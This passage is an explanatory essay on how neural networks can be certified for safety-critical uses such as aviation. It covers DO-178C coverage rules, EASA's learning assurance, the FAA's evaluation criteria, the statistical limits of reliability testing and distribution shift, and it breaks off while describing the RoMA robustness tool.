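# Reliability and Explainability of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Processes

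## What must be shown before a machine may control a safety-critical process?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour is learned from examples rather than written out by a programmer. Companies and public agencies want to use such networks where errors can kill, for example to guide an aircraft down to a runway, warn pilots of a collision, find damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts, or support a medical diagnosis. Before they may do so, someone has to show that the network will fail very rarely, and convince a regulator who did not build it. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software, but their methods depend partly on knowing how the software works, and they know much less about how a trained network works.

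Explainability might recover some of the missing knowledge by showing people how a network arrives at its outputs. People still disagree about whether this is possible, and whether a network that fails rarely enough needs explaining at all.

### The basic terms

A safety-critical process is an activity in which a wrong output can kill, injure or cause grave damage. Under the standard engineering definition, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) repeats in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, reliability is the probability that an item performs a required function without failure, for a specified time and under specified conditions. A reliability figure is therefore meaningful only if the time and conditions are given with it.

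Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and a reliable system can be unsafe. Suppose a warning system is required to tell the pilot to climb whenever another aircraft approaches from below. It could do this a million times without a fault and still send an aircraft into a third one overhead, because whoever wrote the requirement forgot about traffic above. Conversely, a landing aid that switches off on one approach in five is unreliable, yet it may be quite safe if a pilot stands ready to land by hand. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) notes that safety is largely meaningful only for a system in its setting, whereas accuracy is also meaningful for a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) list "What is the system?" as the first of four key questions in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which draws on the engineering of critical systems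 such as flight control.

Certification is a competent body's formal finding that a system meets the safety requirements for its use. To make that finding the body needs assurance, which *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* defines as justified confidence that the system has the properties in question. Reliability and assurance can come apart: a network might in fact fail only once in a billion hours, and nobody would be entitled to certify it until somebody had evidence of that. (Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), *When to Trust AI*, certification is mostly a matter of mathematical proofs about a network's individual decisions. A regulator might accept such a proof as evidence.)

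Aviation assurance levels run from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more developers must do to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. In its 2024 guidance, EASA wrote that it would at first accept no application with machine-learning components, such as neural networks, at level A or B.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend a system to work and have shown that it does. The reliability figure applies only within this domain. For a learned component, EASA requires the domain to specify the range of each operating parameter, how its values are distributed within that range, and how the parameters depend on one another. For example, the lowest acceptable visibility might vary with altitude. The developers then choose training data to match the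 domain. Stefani (2026), writing about the next generation of airborne collision-avoidance systems, notes that the applicant must also demonstrate "completeness", which in EASA's usage means that the data sufficiently cover the whole domain.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and its outputs are numbers, such as a score for each thing the image might show. Layers of simple units compute the outputs from the inputs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give a small example with two inputs, x1 and x2. The first layer computes z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The next computes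 z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2·z2). The outputs are y1 = z3 and y2 = −2·z3 − z4. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, then z1 and z2 are both 1, z3 is 4 and z4 is 1, so y1 is 4 and y2 is −9. If the outputs were scores for "runway" and "no runway", the answer would be "runway", which has the higher score.

Developers set the weights of a real network by training it on examples, most often pairs of an input and the right output. The training procedure repeatedly runs the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. The developers of a network that recognises runways never write down what a runway is. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it serves, but cannot do the same for a weight. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for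 a conference of aviation authorities, concedes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of such a system, and adds that nobody can separate that behaviour from the data and the learning process that produced it.

People call neural networks black boxes for two reasons. The first is complexity. Anybody can follow the dozen weights of the little network above, but reading millions of weights does not show how a network will respond to a new image. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from red to green. It is hard to imagine an engineer predicting that from the weights. The second reason is secrecy, which a law or a contract could end without reducing the complexity. A company keeps its model private, and outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. *Bounding the Black Box*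 (2026) addresses this case, since someone assessing a commercial product from outside cannot use a checking method that needs the network's internal structure.

### The argument, step by step

Most of the disputes about neural networks in safety-critical use turn on one argument.

1. Where a wrong output can cause grave harm, the system may fail only very rarely.
2. Somebody must show this before the system enters service, because the alternative is to find out from the accidents.
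3. The evidence comes from observed results, such as tests and trials, and from knowledge of how the system works, which lets engineers reason about cases that nobody has tried.
4. When the permitted failure rate is very low, observed results do not suffice by themselves.
5. A neural network gives engineers little knowledge of how it works.
6. So either observed results must carry more weight than they have carried before, or engineers must recover the knowledge.

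Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take the old software engineering position that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, so traditional assurance requires a thorough understanding of the internal design of every critical component. They report that such understanding is considered infeasible for AI and machine learning. The United States Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* traces the same difficulty to systems that gain their abilities by learning, without the engineering principles behind traditional design.

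Hardly anyone in aviation contests steps 1 and 2. EASA states that AI cannot lower safety expectations. It also wants operators to watch for worsening performance and changing data after a system enters service, in addition to the evidence required beforehand.

Two papers disagree about Step 4. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes certifying models statistically from their behaviour. This would require no knowledge of a model's internals, so it would work even on a secret model. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues the opposite, using a theorem about measures that depend only on the inputs in the certification data, the right answers and the model's outputs. Such measures include accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The theorem states that two models can exist, only one of them trustworthy,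 that no such measure can tell apart better than chance.

Such a pair could be two networks for finding a runway, one responding to the painted markings and the other to the mown grass alongside. If every certification image contains both, the two networks score the same, but their results diverge at the first airport without grass. The theorem does not show how common such pairs are. Its proof constructs a single hard case, and the paper explicitly disclaims any suggestion that deployed models typically contain one. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee from outputs alone, but a certifier must still decide whether output evidence over a carefully drawn operational design domain is good enough for a given application.

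Step 5 holds for understanding in the everyday sense, but an engineer can know that a network has a property without understanding why. Formal verification provides this knowledge through mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. *Bounding the Black Box* cites a proof of exact safety properties for a collision-avoidance network, but puts the limit for such exact methods at a few thousand neurons.

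One can also object that step 6 offers too few choices. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that it should shift back. If the rest of the system can catch a network's errors before they do harm, the network itself need not meet the full target, and engineers can apply their knowledge to the parts they understand. This seems right, but it only helps where something simpler than the network can recognise a bad output. For example, a check on whether a commanded turn is too steep is much easier to write than a check on whether the object ahead is a runway.

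EASA has not chosen one of these routes. In its 2024 guidance, it asks developers to open the black box "as much as practicable" and sets out separate measures for the risk that remains when they cannot. Others put more hope in recovering the knowledge. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanation to the structural inspection of a building or an airframe: a good test record shows how well a model has done so far, and an inspection might reveal why, including which small precursors of a rare failure the model depends on.

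### Who wants an explanation, and of what

EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and at a suitable time. Much in that definition depends on the audience, and EASA names four groups that want different information.

To find and fix faults, the developer wants to know which input features drive the output, where in the input range the model performs badly, and whether the model has picked up bias from the data. The certifier wants evidence to support a decision, in particular some assurance that the model has no unintended behaviour outside the test cases. An explanation that satisfies a developer, who can try a repair and test again, may be too weak for a certifier, who has to sign off on the system.

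The operator, meaning the pilot or air traffic controller who works with the system, may have only seconds to make a decision. EASA warns that a long explanation is of no use to someone who has no time to absorb it. To study how controllers use explanations in practice, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic. Both programs marked the "relevant" aircraft, those that constrained what a given aircraft could safely do. From these markings, the controllers saw that one program, Hawk, was too cautious. It treated a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead when their speeds differed by 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". The other program, Falcon, also displayed its complete plans, which the controllers valued but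 found a lot to take in.

These findings are preliminary, and neither program was a neural network. Hawk follows rules and Falcon runs an optimisation, so Falcon's difficulty shows that a system can overload its user without any learned weights. The controllers judged the programs by the standards of their own profession. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers might not trust a program, even a transparent and safe one, if it controls traffic in a way that a good controller would not.

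Finally, an accident investigator needs a record. EASA asks for enough data to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs before the accident, to see where cooperation between crew and system broke down, and to identify any unexpected behaviour. Since the guidance covers only models that developers freeze at the time of approval, an investigator could in principle feed the recorded inputs to the same network and reproduce the error. That would establish what the network did but not why, and the investigator needs to know why to judge whether a repair will prevent the next accident. Official safety investigations do not assign blame, but courts and insurers do, and *Explainable AI* raises their question of who should pay if the system fails and causes serious damage.

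EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development explainability is for developers, certifiers and investigators, who want detail about the model's inner workings. Operational explainability is for the end user, who wants to know how the system reached a result, in terms that fit the task. Either kind may come from a model whose workings people can read directly or from a separate method that developers apply after training. EASA calls explainability "impractical" without prior confidence in the model's performance, so it does not treat either kind as a substitute for evidence that the model works.

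The needs for operational and development explainability also change differently as the machine gains authority. In EASA's scheme, a system that only improves a pilot's view of nearby traffic needs no new kind of operational explanation, but one that recommends a diversion airport does. Development explainability is necessary at every level of authority. When a system flies with no human involved, it has no end user, so the only people who need explanations are those who build it, approve it and investigate its failures.

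## Why do the rules for certifying ordinary software not fit a neural network?

Makers of aircraft software usually satisfy regulators by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard published by the American standards body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C, and both EASA and the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it. Much of what a certifier knows about how an aircraft's software works comes from its makers following this standard, which assumes throughout that a person decided what each part of the program should do.

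### How DO-178C works

Developers begin with written requirements, for example that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. They break each requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each of those, and record the links. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

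The tests come from the requirements, not from the code. Developers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests have run. If the tests for every requirement leave some lines unexecuted, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains something that nobody asked for.

Coverage must be more thorough at higher assurance levels. The warning could be a single instruction to sound an alarm if the height is below 500 feet and the gear is up. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and one test at 400 feet with the gear up does that. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, so the developers add a case in which the warning stays silent. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests: 400 feet with the gear up (warning), 400 feet with the gear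 down (silence) and 600 feet with the gear up (silence).

Suppose a programmer added a line to mute the warning when the flaps are fully out and forgot to remove it. None of the three tests involves the flaps, so the line never runs, and the coverage report shows it as untested.

Level D requires no structural coverage. In total, DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

None of these objectives involves calculating how often the software will fail. For large passenger aircraft, regulators require a catastrophic failure to have an average probability of no more than one in 10⁹ per flight hour, but this limit applies to the system as a whole. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail because they can measure how quickly parts wear out. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day and does harm whenever certain inputs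 trigger it. Software therefore receives only an assurance level, and DO-178C warns against inferring a failure rate from that level. In practice, regulators accept software that meets the level A objectives for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. Decades of service support this judgement, although it did not come from a calculation.

### What breaks

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list the points where this procedure fails for a learned component. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that have to get such components approved.

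The first problem is with the requirements. A neural network used as a landing aid may have a written requirement to find the runway, but the training data supplies the detail. If no training image shows a wet runway at dusk, the omission may have the same effect as a missing requirement, and a reviewer cannot find it by reading a document.

Traces fail for a related reason. A developer could link every weight in a network to the requirement "find the runway", but a reviewer would learn nothing from the complete trace.

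In ordinary code, a reviewer can reason from one test to the cases around it. If a landing gear warning sounds at 400 feet, anyone who has read the instruction that triggers it knows that it will also sound at 399. A neural network has no such instruction to read, so its developers need separate evidence that it generalises, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were not in the training data.

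A network also has an error rate, a number that DO-178C leaves out. When ordinary software gives a wrong answer, developers treat it as a defect and remove it. A network that recognises runways will get some fraction of images wrong even if every step of its development went to plan, so the safety assessment has to allow for those errors. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee writing a standard for learned components, equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error.

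Randomness does not seem to explain these difficulties in the networks that regulators are now considering. A network with frozen weights is an ordinary calculation, so the same input should produce the same output every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues make this point, but some people still blame randomness. *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the web page of EUROCAE's committee, ascribes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues are wrong, however, to add that the model will respond consistently to similar inputs, since changing a single pixel changed a network's reading of a traffic light from red to green.

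The last problem is that the network on the aircraft differs slightly from the one the developers trained. Developers train the network on powerful computers with software unsuited to an aircraft, then convert it to run on a small onboard processor, often with less precise numbers. If the trained network scores "runway" at 2.04 and "no runway" at 2.01, but the converted version keeps only one decimal place, both scores become 2.0 and the two answers tie. Someone who checks only that the onboard code follows its own specification will not notice the change.

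### Full coverage from one test

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a single test can give a network 100% coverage. The small network from the previous section shows how. Written as a program, it has six lines:

```
z1 = relu(x1 + x2)
z2 = relu(x1 - x2)
z3 = relu(z1 + 3*z2)
z4 = relu(-z1 + 2*z2)
y1 = z3
y2 = -2*z3 - z4
```

Let x1 and x2 be the brightness of two pixels, y1 the score for "runway" and y2 the score for "no runway". The tester chooses an image that shows a runway, with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Then z1 = 1, z2 = 0, z3 = 1 and z4 = 0, so y1 = 1 and y2 = −2. The score for "runway" is higher, so the test passes.

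That test ran all six lines. It also satisfies the stricter criteria, because it covered both outcomes of the program's only decision. That decision is inside relu, which replaces negative sums with zero, and two of the four sums were positive and two were negative.

Yet this network is useless, because it reports a runway whenever the image contains any light, even over open sea or forest. Relu never returns a negative number, so y1 is never below zero and y2 is never above zero. Any light makes z1 positive, which makes z3 and y1 positive too, so y1 is higher than y2. In total darkness, the two scores tie.

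Any sensible tester would run a second test with an image of the sea, which would expose the fault at once, but the coverage figure does not show that this test is missing. In the gear warning, the unwanted behaviour came from a separate line of code, which stood out because no test ran it. In a network, wanted and unwanted behaviour come from the same few lines of arithmetic, and every input runs nearly all of them.

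One finer measure would require a test for every combination of units that are on (positive) and off (zero). The little network has four units and so sixteen conceivable combinations, but only four can occur when the inputs are brightnesses, so four tests would cover them. A network with a thousand units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, a number with over 300 digits, and nobody can list the ones that can occur in a large network. Even a complete set of tests would leave doubt, because the outputs vary within each combination and each test checks only one input.

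### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs, and be robust, including to small disturbances in its inputs.

Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests at each level. EASA adds another V for the learning, which makes a W:

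1. The developers specify the learned component and its operational design domain.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They train the model.
4. They test the trained model on data that they kept out of the training.
5. They convert the model into the program that will run on the aircraft. DO-178C still applies to this program as software.
6. They check that the converted model performs as well as the trained one, and that the whole system meets its requirements.

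Each step addresses one of the problems above. Because the data take the place of detailed requirements, EASA expects developers to define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data would be, and then check the data against that definition. Developers also keep a record that links each version of the model to its data and its training run, instead of tracing each line of code to a requirement. This record can help an investigator find the source of a fault, such as a batch of wrong labels, but it does not show what any weight is for.

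Developers must also document every change between the trained model and the onboard one, and show that the changes have not made it worse. If they later move the model to a different processor, they must determine which evidence they need to produce again. They need to qualify the training software only if they rely on the training process to yield a safe model. EASA would prefer that they examine the finished model.

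Generalisation is the hardest part. EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model can do on new data than on the data its developers have already seen. Mathematicians can derive such limits, but they usually assume that the new data come from the same source as the old, and for large networks the limits are often too loose to be useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with extensive testing. EASA funded the MLEAP research project to look for practical methods.

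Learning assurance resembles DO-178C in that developers meet a list of objectives and the regulator infers from this that the product is good. A long service record supports that inference for ordinary software, but learning assurance has hardly any service record, so for now trust in it depends on how reasonable its objectives look.

### What the FAA wants to measure

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the standard now in preparation puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model installed on the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence. The examples in the table are for a network that estimates the distance to a runway.

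| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Average gap between estimated and recorded distance |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside | The distance it gives when there is no runway in view |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in actual use | Typical error on approaches to new airports |
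| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | A margin of 30 metres either way |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Change in distance when the image is 1% brighter |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Images for every permitted mix of height, light and weather |

Sensitivity is easy to calculate for the six-line network. If x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, then y1 is 4. If x1 then rises by 0.01, y1 rises by 0.04, four times as much. For a large network that processes real images, engineers can do the same calculation at any chosen image, but they still need to know whether the network is much more sensitive at some other image.

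Engineers can assess all six characteristics from data, inputs and outputs, without understanding the network's weights. The FAA's list thus emphasizes observed results more, whereas EASA also requires explainability for any application that affects safety. EASA wrote general guidance before approving anything, while the FAA takes individual applications through its existing procedures and plans to write general policy from what it learns. For now, both agencies limit their work to models that developers freeze before deployment.

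### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace gave the FAA one of its first cases. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilot. Ordinary software can calculate this altitude, but that takes a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, and the function is at level D.

Collins submitted a paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the data and training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA usually uses for novel questions. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify machine learning if the applicant supplies good data and analysis.

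The case is limited evidence because two of the worst problems never arose. Level D does not require structural coverage or tracing code to detailed requirements. The network also replaced a known calculation, so for any flight an engineer could presumably run the slow method and see whether the network's answer was close. That check would not be possible for a network that recognises runways, because nobody has an exact method for doing so, even a slow one.

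Regulators have so far kept networks out of more dangerous functions, and EASA's 2024 guidance excludes levels A and B. In ordinary systems, engineers can often give a component a lower level than the function it serves, because an independent component would catch its failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no such reduction for a learned component, and the FAA granted Collins none. This makes it harder, for now, to follow the advice to aim for safe use of AI instead of safe AI. An engineer who surrounds a network with simpler protective equipment may get a safer aircraft, but cannot use that equipment to justify a lower level for the network.

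### Where aviation's rules stand

In September 2026, neither the joint committee's standard nor EASA's new rules for learned components were final.

The joint committee's standard is numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by the engineering society SAE International. It is the intended counterpart of DO-178C for learned components, and both regulators helped to write it. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and expects to publish supporting material and worked use cases in mid-2027.

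The delay matters most to EASA, which wanted to rely on the standard in its own rules. The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

EASA's 2024 guidance was never binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives that it can refer to in individual projects. On 10 November 2025, it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with specifications for AI that assists people or works together with them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to carry the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed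 in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

On 3 June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts; and advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. EASA numbers degrees of machine authority from 1 to 3, separately from the assurance levels A to E. A level 1 assistant could still have a high assurance level if its bad advice could cause a crash.

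Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA mentions none in its September 2026 summary of its AI work, though it deals mainly with guidance and research. The US research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

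### Other industries and the EU AI Act

The carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, is much like DO-178C. It grades functions from A to D (here D is the most demanding) and recommends stricter coverage for higher grades. It deals with malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with systems that work as designed but still misjudge a situation, as a network may. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, builds on both for AI in road vehicles, with guidance on data, training and the safety argument. As a "publicly available specification", it has a lower status than a full international standard. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so they don't have to convince a regulator before putting a network on the road.

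Medical regulators have approved far more networks than aviation regulators have. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised over 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025. The usual standard for medical software, IEC 62304, sets no coverage target, and the evidence for a device that reads scans mostly concerns its accuracy on patients' images. This approach suits a network better than DO-178C does, but it is less strict. Regulators can accept that more easily when a doctor checks the output and an error harms one patient at a time.

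Nuclear engineers are among the most cautious. They keep reactor shutdown systems as simple as possible and back them up with others of a different design. An international nuclear standard suggests that nobody should normally claim a failure rate lower than about one in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system, even after the most careful development. A 2024 joint paper on AI by the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators offers considerations for developers but sets no binding rules.

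The EU's AI Act applies across all these industries. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, an AI system is high-risk if, for example, it is a safety component in transport infrastructure or in robot-assisted surgery. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. They must also make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output.

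These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027. This group would probably include a safety component in a power station. High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also clarifies that software that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no danger.

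White & Case list machinery and aviation equipment under the 2028 date too, but the Act applies to both mainly through other laws. An unofficial commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, explains that the amendment takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law. For aircraft, the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the high-risk requirements. Aircraft makers will therefore mostly follow EASA's version of the Act's requirements.

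## Why can testing alone not show that a network is reliable enough?

Engineers can measure how often a network errs by running it on inputs with known answers, and much of the evidence the FAA wants rests on such measurements. This works well for modest reliability targets, but no test programme can run long enough to observe a rate as low as one failure per billion flight hours, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

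That limit is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a critical system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft carries many such systems.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After such a run, testers usually rule out any failure rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/T.

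A thousand hours of testing without a failure support a claim of no more than three failures per thousand hours. A claim of no more than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour needs 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives the same number of hours for its most demanding level. If the system fails once during a test of T hours, the upper limit on its hourly failure rate rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T.

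Testers can run many copies at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how much this shortens the average wait for a single failure. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
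|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few to tell a good system from one that is ten times worse. To distinguish them with small risks of error, Butler and Finelli would wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Testers also can't safely extrapolate from how a program improves as developers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

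Systems that seldom have to act need less testing time. If a system receives ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.14 million years of testing. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the time falls to 1.3 years, and at one input a month it falls to 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might be such a system, although Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to run, and that someone or something must also check each answer.

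Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful about testing small programs. About 4.6 million tests without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in a million uses at 99% confidence, and a computer can run that many. Some programs can even be tested on every possible input. Ashmore's example program takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, and a modest 32-core machine could test all 134 million combinations within a day. Testing every input is not feasible for a network that processes images, since even a 10-by-10 image with only black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

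Faster computers have made very long tests feasible in simulation, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years. But a reliability claim based on these tests depends on whether the simulator accurately represents real operation and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

### What an assessor must already believe

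In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failures. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000.

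An assessor with good reason to trust the system beforehand can claim higher reliability, but the claim then rests nearly entirely on that prior trust. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to claim even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand hours, must more or less believe the claim before the test begins.

With ordinary aircraft software, this belief comes from how developers wrote and reviewed the code. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the development method can justify such a strong belief, even for ordinary software. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. Learning assurance is too new to have such a record.

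Daniels and Tudor object to treating software as if it failed at a constant random rate. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. Running extra copies at the same time would not have revealed the fault sooner, because they would all have processed the same dates. The same objection applies to networks, since a landing aid tested on a million approaches in one summer has still not been tested in snow.

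### When use differs from the test

This arithmetic is valid only if testers draw their cases from the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in service. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a network and the data it receives in use. Ordinary software can have a similar problem. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4. On its first flight in 1996, Ariane 5's greater sideways speed produced a number too large for the space reserved for it, and the rocket was lost within a minute.

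Networks are more exposed, because nobody chose which features of the input they respond to. A network may learn a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, where they trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other.

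The network's score was how often it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system. The likely reason is that X-rays carry traces of where they were taken. A network trained to identify the source was right more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking patients only by hospital would have scored about 0.86 on the first test. Testing on more images from the same two sources would have made the 0.931 more precise without exposing the problem.

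A related difficulty is underspecification, which means that the training data and the test do not determine which of several rules a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting points. Copies that read eye scans scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. These copies came from ordinary training, unlike the constructed case behind the theorem about two models that no output measure can tell apart.

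Developers who find such a fault will want to retrain the network, which usually means starting the test record again. Daniels and Tudor note that any change to software restarts the count of failure-free hours unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier results. A programmer who corrects one line can sometimes argue that the rest of the program still behaves as before, but developers can rarely argue this after retraining, because it may alter every weight.

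### Right on average and right every time

A high average score can also hide failures that matter when a process uses a model repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a family counted as solved only if the model answered all four variants correctly on four tries each, the same five models averaged 86%.

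Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra in accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points on whole families.

GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same few questions every time. With its 2.2% error rate, it would have solved about 70% of the families if the errors had been randomly distributed, but it solved 92%. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. A tester who picked one of those three would have seen few errors.

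Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. The best models were more accurate than a typical person, since individual people got 91% of the original questions right. The study shows that a model's correct answer to one question may be weak evidence that it will get a near-identical one right.

### The statistical reply

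*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a statistical certification in which a regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then estimates the network's failure probability with two tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the first tool, which examines the surroundings of a single input:

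1. Take an image and make, say, 1,000 copies, each with small random changes.
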